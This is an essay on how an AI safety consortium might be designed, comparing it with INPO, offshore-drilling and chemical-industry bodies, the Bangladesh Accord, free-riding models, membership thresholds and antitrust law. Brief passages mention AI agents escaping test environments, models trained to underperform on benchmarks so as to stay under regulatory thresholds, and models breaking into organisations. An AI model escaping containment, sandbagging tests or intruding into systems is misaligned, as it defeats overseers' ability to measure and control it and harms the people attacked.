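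Safety is also harder to measure for AI, and a bad measure can be worse than none. In 2009 BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, although an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people during that decade. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as preventing falls, more than the control of major hazards. In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing 11 workers. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests and concluding that its agents won't escape a test environment.

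AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas the utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regions. RAND, which studied seven US security regimes for lessons about AI, warns that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate.

But competition is also a reason to have a consortium. Trout argues that rivals can copy much of what a firm learns from safety research, so each firm has too little reason to pay for it. Utilities needed INPO to make them care about other plants, and AI developers may also need a joint body to share the cost of work that none of them would do alone.

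If governments treat AI as a strategic asset, they may limit what a consortium can share across borders. They may also rescue a developer they consider essential. A firm that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent a disaster, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". The operators who founded INPO had seen orders for new reactors disappear after an accident. Leading AI developers, by contrast, might expect their government to keep them in business for fear that China would take the lead.

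### The oil industry's version of INPO

After the 2010 oil spill, the commission that investigated it urged oil companies to copy the nuclear industry by creating a safety institute like INPO, and called for stronger government regulation as well.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill saw good reasons to expect that an oil industry safety institute modeled on the nuclear industry's would succeed. One company's blowout had hurt the whole industry, and oil companies could easily afford an institute. They also needed federal leases to drill, so the government could require them to join. But reactors stay in one place and use a few known designs, whereas rigs move and oil companies keep introducing new technology. The oil industry was also more fragmented, and its companies worried about trade secrets and antitrust claims. AI has fewer firms than oil, but otherwise its problems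 are closer to the oil industry's than to the nuclear industry's.

The commission therefore proposed a modified INPO. The new institute's staff, with experts on loan from the industry, would audit companies, starting with the riskiest operations. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. Above all, the new institute had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. API wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it also lobbied against stricter rules. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

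In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Nieves-Zárate, 2023) reports that API controls the centre closely, approving its board members, charter and annual plans and reviewing what it publishes. Oil producers, contractors, service companies and industry associations have seats on the board, but workers do not.

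The centre relies on audits by outside firms rather than peer visits like INPO's. Since June 2015, operators in federal waters have had to use a firm the centre has accredited to audit their safety management systems, which are their plans and procedures for identifying and controlling hazards. The rules require auditors to be independent of the operator but don't specify how to ensure this. Membership is voluntary for companies outside API. In March 2021 the centre had 18 members, in an industry with about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors.

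The audits have become more consistent. Almost half the findings in the second round, which covered 60 safety systems, were deficiencies. The third round covered 52 and found that every operator had a system but many weren't following it properly. More than 60 per cent of the deficiencies were in the same five areas as before, including hazard analysis and equipment maintenance. The auditors mostly worked through a checklist, which INPO discourages.

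Nieves-Zárate concludes that API had more influence after the disaster than before. Its standard became the basis of the mandatory safety systems, and its own centre now accredits the people who check them. The federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), needed API's expertise and resources. BSEE can order its own audits and penalise operators, but the enforcement actions it has published mainly concerned missed deadlines and missing documents.

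### Whether offshore drilling became safer

*Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), a report by the US National Academies, found that the industry still hadn't built the safety body that the Deepwater Horizon commission asked for. It suggested making the Center for Offshore Safety independent of the American Petroleum Institute and requiring every offshore company to join. The centre's director replied that it had already adopted several of the recommended programmes, and said "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

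A later assessment, the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), was more positive. It credited the industry and BSEE with real progress, including the centre itself, mandatory safety systems, better well-control training, and new companies that can cap a leaking well in deep water. But it found no industry-wide effort to strengthen safety culture, and the data were too immature to estimate the risk of another catastrophe. Companies were also reluctant to report near misses, partly because they lacked the legal protection that aviation gives to safety data.

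The centre's statistics have large gaps. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the centre with strengthening companies' safety systems and sharing lessons, but calculates that its reports included only 3 of the 12 occupational deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024. Members accounted for 78 per cent of offshore activity in 2024, but several major drilling contractors hadn't joined, including Transocean, which had operated the Deepwater Horizon.

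Deaths don't show a clear improvement either. They averaged one a year from 2014 to 2018, then rose to six in both 2019 and 2020 before falling to two in 2021, according to the National Academies. These numbers are too small to show that safety got worse, and deaths at work are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

Even a large fall in accidents might not be due to the reforms. BSEE (2025) counted 124 active rigs in 2010 and 49 in 2024. If accidents per rig had stayed the same, the total would have dropped by about 60 per cent without any improvement in safety. The Gulf had also gone three decades without a major spill before 2010, so a decade without one afterwards would be weak evidence that the reforms worked.

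The centre shows how a recommendation to copy INPO can go wrong, but not whether INPO's method would work for oil, because the industry never tried it. Oil companies had a shared disaster, plenty of money and a detailed design, but the government didn't make them build an independent institute, so they set up an institute that their trade association could control. An AI accident could lead to the same result. The Frontier Model Forum's policy against lobbying reduces one of the problems API had, but the founders of the planned Standards Authority could still keep control of its leadership and budget.

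### Nuclear comparisons in AI research

Researchers have also compared AI with nuclear technology more broadly, including weapons and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched three research databases and the wider web for English-language papers and reports, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She excluded works that made no recommendations about AI or didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

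Hatz sorts the works into four categories: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The last is the most relevant to a consortium, and she finds researchers most optimistic about it. They propose, for example, requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do.

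The comparison is weaker for international control. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Some researchers therefore suggest monitoring chips instead, but chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them wouldn't help much once a developer had published a model's weights. AI also changes faster than treaties do, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. People agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

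Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful in three ways, even if the technologies aren't very similar. It provides concepts, such as deterrence. It shows past mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve America's lead. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments have seriously considered similar ones before.

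This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an AI version of a nuclear institution would work. Even a warning from nuclear history depends on some similarity between the two cases. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan matters for AI only if China would distrust an American proposal for similar reasons, which seems likely but needs its own evidence. Hatz's selection also favours people who found the comparison worth making, so we can't tell from the review how often the comparison misleads.

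### The bodies that history forgets

A similar bias affects studies of safety consortia. Simpson and colleagues chose aviation and nuclear power because consortia had been important to safety in both. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for features that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food have in common. Successful industries are a sensible source of ideas, but studying only them can't show which features caused their success.

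Studying only the safety bodies that lasted can mislead researchers about why they lasted. Suppose 100 industries set up safety bodies, all with enthusiastic chief executives, and only ten of the bodies last. A researcher who studied those ten might conclude that enthusiasm explained their survival, even though the other 90 had it too. The 90 would be harder to study, since a failed body may leave few records and nobody to interview.

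The oil spill commission avoided some of this bias by including two failures. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged their exposure to falling house prices. The second failure began when electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Both schemes failed even though their members were expert and well funded.

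A consortium can survive without succeeding. The National Association of Securities Dealers lasted for decades, including the years when it failed to police Nasdaq's dealers.

Comparing similar firms under different rules is more informative. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Working conditions may have differed, but differences between companies can't explain the whole gap. Regulation probably explains some of it, since North Sea regulators already required the kind of safety system that API had spent years opposing in the United States.

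### When a difference matters

Some critics reject a comparison as soon as they find a difference, such as AI being software, unlike a nuclear reactor. No two industries are identical, so this standard would rule out learning from any of them. A critic should be able to say which part of the older body's work an AI consortium couldn't do because of the difference.

INPO's annual meeting, where chief executives hear every plant's grade, depends on a small group of people who care what the others think of them. A similar meeting could work for AI, since there are only a few leading developers. INPO's inspections are harder to copy because the inspectors must be able to look at everything without helping a competitor. Developers could hire permanent inspectors and bar them from joining a rival for some time afterwards, but they would lose part of INPO's usefulness, because working engineers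 would no longer bring good ideas back to their own employers.

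## Which companies must belong

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, so none of them can ignore its standards while the others pay to meet them. An AI consortium would begin with a few founders. Some capable developers would rather stay out, and some careless ones might join only to improve their reputation.

### Why a developer would rather stay outside

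In economists' models of free riding, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues used this test in 1983 to study price cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without cutting its own output. In 1994 Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties.

Suppose five equal developers would each lose 10 by holding back a risky model. Each one that holds back lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt them all, which is worth 4 to every developer, including itself. If k developers join a consortium and hold back, each member gets 4k − 10 and each outsider gets 4k.

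| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | – |

If all five developers held back, each would get 10 instead of 0. But a developer that joins gives up 10 and gets back only 4 from its own restraint. Joining leaves it 6 worse off whatever the others do, so no developer joins.

Now suppose the pact is void with fewer than three members. If three developers have joined, each gets 2. None of them would leave, because the pact would end and the one that left would get 0. Neither of the two outsiders would join, because its gain would fall from 12 to 6. The five together gain 30, instead of the 50 they would gain if everyone joined. Each outsider gains six times as much as a member, so every developer would prefer to let three others join first, and if they all wait, no pact forms.

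If the minimum were raised to five, the members' threat to stop cooperating when one developer left would be weak. The other four would still get 6 each by carrying on, so they would be tempted to waive the rule, and the developer that left would know it. With a minimum of three, the two left behind would lose 2 each by continuing, so their threat to stop is believable. Barrett reached a similarly discouraging result for treaties, finding that one with no outside enforcer could attract many members only when cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway.

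A penalty on outsiders works better. With a penalty of 6, a developer no longer gains by leaving a pact of five, because it would get 16 − 6 = 10, the same as it gets inside. Any penalty above 6 makes joining the better choice whatever the others do. The penalty could be a fine, a lost government contract or more expensive insurance, and if it works, no developer incurs it.

The model leaves out that real developers differ in size, meet repeatedly and can retaliate, and that restraint is a matter of degree. It counts only what developers gain, although most of the people an accident could hurt don't work for one. It also omits customers who would switch to developers outside the pact. If an outsider won business worth 2 from each member that held back, a developer that left a pact of five would get 16 + 8 = 24, and the penalty needed to keep it in would rise from 6 to 14. The true figure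 is probably closer to 14, since AI developers compete closely on release dates.

### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

A weakly policed consortium can have the opposite problem, adverse selection, meaning that it tends to attract the worst performers. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied example.

The Bhopal gas leak of December 1984 killed thousands of residents. Canadian chemical makers started the Responsible Care program the following year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a U.S. trade group, adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and transport. They reported on their own progress, and for years the association neither required outside checks nor expelled firms that fell short.

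Polluters had more to gain from the programme's name than clean firms did, because they had more to hide. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether polluters had joined. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared plants with others of similar size in the same industry. The firms that joined were dirtier than those that didn't. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly.

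Dirty firms might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a firm would join from the pollution record of its other plants, so that a plant's own record didn't determine its group. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, while pollution across the sample fell by about 4 per cent a year. The method assumes that a firm's other plants affect a given plant only through the decision to join, which is debatable because all of a firm's plants share its managers and budget.

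By contrast, the same two economists estimated in a companion study of 2,963 plants up to 2005 that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 69 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI consortium might do well at preventing escapes from test environments, which embarrass developers, but badly at limiting harm to other people.

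From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Martina Vidovic, Michael Delgado and Neha Khanna (2019) studied emissions under the new rule and found no clear sign that certification had made members cleaner than comparable plants. The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for managing its pollution, and a firm can have a good system on paper and still pollute. Expulsion may matter more than certification. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found signs that associations willing to expel members could avoid attracting the worst firms.

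The Frontier Model Forum screens applicants more carefully than the chemical association did, but it has no inspectors either. If membership became a selling point, the developers with the weakest safety records would have the most reason to apply.

### Computing power, test scores and revenue

A compulsory scheme avoids adverse selection by requiring every firm above a threshold to join. For AI, lawmakers and developers have mainly considered thresholds based on computing power, benchmark scores and revenue.

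Computing power is an attractive test for membership because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can stay below such a threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by using less computing power in training and more each time the model answers a question. Better methods also make the threshold outdated. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years.

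A benchmark score is closer to what people worry about, and Hassabis would use one to define a "Frontier-class" model. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the listed tests, or submit it without the tools that customers will give it. Hassabis also suggests raising the threshold as the best models improve. A model that was good enough at hacking to need review in 2026 may then fall below the threshold in 2028, even though it is just as good at hacking. Somebody would have to check whether defences had improved by then.

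Revenue is the easiest criterion to audit, and it spares start-ups. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan draft circulated in June, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. It counts developers as large if they had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that passed $500 million in February could therefore wait until the next January before the duty applied. A company that was funded by investors and had no sales might never reach the threshold, however capable its models were.

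The four developers below are invented. The lines are 10²⁶ operations, a score of 80 out of 100 and $500 million.

| Developer | Training operations | Score | Revenue | Which lines it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10²⁶ | 90 | $10 billion | All three |
| Newcomer living on investment | 2 × 10²⁶ | 88 | None | Computing power and score |
| Start-up that distilled a rival's model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 84 | $80 million | Score |
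| Retailer with a modest chatbot | 10²⁴ | 40 | $50 billion | Revenue |

A sensible rule would require membership of any developer that crosses either the computing line or the score line, and use revenue only to set its fees. This would cover more than the established laboratory, the only developer that crosses all three lines, and would leave out the retailer, which crosses only the revenue line and does not belong in a frontier safety body. The consortium would still need the power to add a developer that had plainly and deliberately kept itself under both lines. That power could be abused, so the criteria would have to be public, and a company that was rejected or forced to join would need a way to appeal.

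### Openly released models and Chinese developers

A developer that publishes its model's weights can meet some of a consortium's rules but not others. It can submit the model for testing before release, but it can't monitor or recall the copies afterwards. Testers would also have to examine the model with its safeguards removed, because some of the people who download it will retrain it to remove them.

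Exempting open-weight developers from the rules would reward companies that publish weights to escape them, and excluding these developers from the consortium would leave a large part of the industry unsupervised. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised a letter supporting open-weight models, and AI's biggest companies except Anthropic signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). A consortium hostile to open release would therefore struggle to recruit members. The obvious compromise is to admit all developers as members but set different duties for each type of release: stricter tests before an open release, because published weights cannot be recalled, and monitoring after a closed one.

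Chinese developers are harder to include because the existing consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, exists partly to defend its members against them. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information on "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider collects a model's answers, against its terms of service, to build a competing model. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. The Forum could not easily share its detection methods with the companies it suspects.

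In the coalition model, a pact that excludes Chinese developers leaves its members worse off than the firms outside it. If two of the five developers are Chinese and the three American ones form a pact, the Americans get 2 each and the Chinese firms get 12. David Sacks makes the same point when he complains that approval rules help China. Outsiders would have less of an advantage if they faced penalties or restrictions, as they eventually would under Hassabis's compulsory tests for foreign models. Sam Altman has proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify both countries and companies. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described access to frontier models and markets as the forum's leverage.

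Both plans depend on Chinese developers wanting something that members control. A company that makes most of its sales in China, and can match American models at a lower price, may not want it enough. Controls on deployment also can't stop an American from downloading published weights. A narrower arrangement might do better for now. Chinese and American developers could exchange emergency contacts and accident warnings without sharing anything that would help either side build a better model. WANO has kept Russian and Western nuclear operators in one organisation through the war in Ukraine.

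### Suppliers and business customers

Cloud and chip companies know who is buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, and they could refuse to sell it. They would be useful to a consortium but poor judges of its members, because they would be reporting on their best customers. Some are also developers and already belong to the Forum. A legal duty to report very large training runs would make them share what they know without giving them more votes. An agreement among suppliers to cut off non-members would provide the penalty that the coalition model requires, but it would be a group boycott, which could violate competition law.

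Banks, hospitals and software firms use models without building them, and they often see failures first. They can also create dangers that the developer never tested for, for example when a bank lets an agent move money. There are far too many for all to be full members, and most have no view on how to train a model safely. INPO handled a similar problem with a separate programme for suppliers, though some reactor startups have yet to join it. An AI consortium could admit business users as associates that report incidents and receive warnings. A firm that substantially retrains a model should count as a developer, because its version may behave quite differently from the original.

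Large customers such as banks could also reward membership by buying only from members. A bank may lawfully adopt that policy by itself, but banks would need legal advice before agreeing on it together.

### Cohere's "cartel" charge

The sharpest attack on the founders' plans came from Cohere, a smaller competitor that supplies models to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, published the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which called the leading laboratories "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects that a few dominant American companies would write them, decide how fast the technology advances and ask for relief from competition law at the same time.

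Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC chose three credit-rating agencies whose ratings would count in its capital rules, without publishing criteria for how another firm could qualify. Gomez notes that there were still only three 25 years later, before their mortgage ratings failed. The SEC had recognised several more in between, but mergers brought the number back to three. In his second example, from 1985 a European exemption let carmakers control who could sell and service their cars, on the grounds that cars were complex and safety-critical. The EU loosened those restrictions in 2002. Both cases suggest that a safety body needs published entry criteria that an outsider can meet.

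*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) argued that a cartel was unlikely to last because technology executives are too competitive to keep to one and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants no part of it. Cohere also has a commercial interest in Gomez's argument, since it sells itself as an alternative for customers who don't want to depend on American providers. *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* (Riehl, 2026) reported a surge of enquiries in June. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make Gomez or the founders wrong.

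His essay treats a slowdown and a common standard as one thing, though they would affect Cohere in opposite ways. A slowdown that bound only the leading laboratories would help Cohere, as cartels help the firms outside them in d'Aspremont's model. A standard that bound every company could hurt it badly, because three large companies can spread the cost of tests and audits over far more sales. Cohere has better grounds to complain about the standard, and a consortium could address much of that complaint with inexpensive tests, fees that rise with revenue and an open seat on the committee that writes the standards.

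The accusation found support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

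### What rivals may lawfully agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn price-fixing and the division of customers whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

Much of what a safety consortium does should be legal under antitrust law. Rivals can warn each other of attacks, fund joint research and write a common test, provided they don't use the meetings to share prices or release plans. Each developer can also decide alone to delay a model, even if it hopes the others will follow. A standards organisation that notifies the government of its work can limit any damages it owes to the actual loss instead of three times the loss, but the companies taking part don't get this protection. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination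 Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Membership rules can break the law. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit stood to lose sales to a plastic rival, so they recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote an American fire-safety code and vote to keep the plastic out. The plastic may or may not have been dangerous, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that the steel makers could be liable for packing the vote.

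Safety isn't a general defence to antitrust claims. The engineers' professional society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) because the Sherman Act doesn't let firms argue that competition itself is harmful.

### A joint slowdown

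An agreement to slow down is much riskier under antitrust law than an agreement on how to test, because developers compete largely on how fast they improve. The closest precedents involve carmakers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those firms were delaying something that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. After the engineers' case, though, a US court probably could not give that difference much weight.

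On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They seek triple damages and an order to stop, and allege that paying subscribers would be harmed because their products would improve more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public remarks and contains no leaked documents. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

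The consumer plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case is weak on whether the companies agreed to slow down. Executives can each say that the industry should slow down without agreeing to do it, and the work that OpenAI confirmed was on a standards body. The plaintiffs would need to show that the four companies committed to a slower pace and that subscribers lost something as a result. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because triple damages on millions of subscriptions would be a very large sum and discovery would give the plaintiffs access to the companies' files.

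### Guidance and exemptions in 2026

Developers had little official guidance when they most wanted it. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, according to the FTC. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told them to ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. A shared library of jailbreaks does none of these, but a slowdown could be said to restrict output and suppress innovation. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

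Congress already protects companies that share warnings about cyberattacks, but only temporarily. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap keeps the protection in force until 11 December 2026 and that banks and utilities want it extended to 2035.

In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar measure for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. It would protect companies that work together in good faith and exclusively on defined AI security risks. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office calls the protection an affirmative defence, so somebody could still sue a developer, which would have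 to prove that it met the conditions. Rules against price-fixing and monopoly would stay in place, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

The sponsors talk mostly about Chinese copying, but the bill may cover more than that. According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, companies could also agree to delay or limit releases if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the delay. Representative Bob Latta proposed a stronger version in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* states that such cooperation, including coordinated delay, "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier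 in the year.

Supporters of the bill say that legal uncertainty alone does damage. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November disagreed about the remedy, rejecting an exemption but welcoming guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Such guidance could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells firms whether it would challenge a plan they describe. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it as the technology changes.

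A letter from the department would suit a consortium's ordinary work but not a slowdown, because it states only what the department intends and can't stop consumers from suing. Developers that want to slow down together would need a statute or a government order. If Congress writes a statute, the notice requirement in the Schiff-Banks bill is a good start, but the statute should also make each delay expire on a fixed date unless an official who has seen the evidence renews it. Otherwise three companies could keep a rival's product and their own next models off the market for as long as they liked.

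## Seats for governments, workers and the public

Antitrust law can protect a developer's customers and competitors from a bad agreement, but it gives no say to an office worker whose job a model might automate or a hospital that an AI agent might hack. A safety consortium could give such outsiders, and the governments that answer to them, any of four degrees of say in its decisions.

| Degree of say | What the group can do | Example |
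|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Comment before others decide | Anyone who answers NIST's request for comments on a draft |
| Observing | Attend, read the papers and speak, but not vote | The World Health Organization at the council that harmonises drug rules |
| Voting | Help to decide | Public governors on FINRA's board |
| Enforcing | Start a case that can bind a member, even if other members object | Unions in the Bangladesh Accord, described below |

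Seats give a group influence only if other members sometimes need its votes. Suppose a board of 13 decides by simple majority, so seven votes win. If developers hold seven seats, they can outvote the other six members every time. If developers hold six seats, independent experts five and workers two, and each group votes together, any two groups can outvote the third, so the workers' two votes matter as much as the developers' six. But if one expert regularly votes with the developers, that makes seven votes, and the developers can ignore the workers.

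### Arguments for a vote, and objections

The simplest argument for giving affected groups seats is that they bear harm that developers don't count. A developer deciding whether to delay a model weighs its own lost sales against its own losses from an accident, but most of the damage may fall on others.

Affected groups may also know things that firms don't. On 23 April 2013, workers at Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, Bangladesh, saw large cracks in the walls. Managers ordered them back in the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for Western brands had visited some of the factories without examining the structure. This argument has limits for AI because victims don't always notice an incident, as was the case for two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

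Legitimacy is the third reason, because people may distrust a body that ignores their concerns, as Nguyen and colleagues warned.

Critics reply that a union official can't judge a test for biological weapons, that adding groups slows decisions, and that leaks become more likely as more people see dangerous results. These are good reasons to keep some people out of some meetings. There is time to vote on a standard that will apply for years, but a warning about a new jailbreak should go out without a vote. Pilots' unions already sit on aviation's Safety Team under its confidentiality rules.

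Germany offers some evidence on delay and cost. Companies that became stock corporations before 10 August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while small ones that did so later were exempt. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared the two groups and found that worker seats hadn't reduced investment and may have raised it. A company's board has a narrower job than a safety consortium, so this weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

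Deciding who speaks for whom is harder. *Stitching Governance for Labour Rights* (2023) distinguishes campaign groups, which claim to represent workers, from unions, which have structures for representing them. Campaigners can put pressure on a company quickly, and unions can then negotiate with a mandate. Neither is quite suited to representing the people AI might harm, because most of them don't belong to a union and nobody has been elected to represent everyone a cyberattack might hurt.

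### The Accord and the Alliance

After the Rana Plaza building collapse, two bodies inspected Bangladeshi garment factories at the same time. One was set up under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding five-year agreement that global brands and trade unions signed on 15 May 2013, according to The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Unions held half the seats on the Accord's steering committee and the chair came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), so neither side could outvote the other. Four campaign groups signed as witnesses and had no vote.

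Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that summer. Bangladeshi labour leaders advised it, but unions weren't parties to the agreement and couldn't take a brand to arbitration. In *When Industrial Democracy meets Corporate Social Responsibility*, Donaghey and Reinecke contrast corporate programmes, which tend to treat workers as passive recipients, with industrial democracy, which requires that the people affected have representatives.

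Reinecke and Donaghey (2023), in *Creating Representation through Industrial Democracy versus CSR*, treat the two bodies as a natural experiment. The comparison is good by the standards of this subject, because both responded to the same disaster in the same industry. But brands chose which one to join, and the two used much the same engineering standard and shared some factories, which would have narrowed any difference between them.

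The Alliance and the Accord reported similar repair rates. When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its active factories had finished 93 per cent of the required repairs and that 428 of them had completed their whole original plan. The Accord, which covered more than twice as many factories, had reached about 85 per cent when its first agreement ended in May 2018 and passed 90 per cent by 2020. Each body counted its own repairs, and dropping a slow factory could raise its percentage. Still, the figures give no sign that union seats led to more repairs. Both bodies enforced repairs mainly by having brands stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

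The unions' powers made more difference to the brands. In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, filed complaints alleging that two brands had failed to make their suppliers complete repairs on time or to help make the work affordable. A tribunal in The Hague unanimously let the cases proceed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win*. Both brands then settled before the arbitrators ruled on whether they had broken the agreement, and the public never learned the brands' names. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or around $13,000 each. Two cases in five years isn't many, but the threat of a case may have influenced other brands.

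Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord's success to the combination of real power for worker representatives, legally binding terms and a duty to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. That is plausible, but the Alliance's record suggests that the threat to stop buying accounted for much of that success. Anner also found that 228 new unions had registered by the end of 2014, before the government began rejecting far more applications. The global unions therefore represented workers who mostly had no union of their own.

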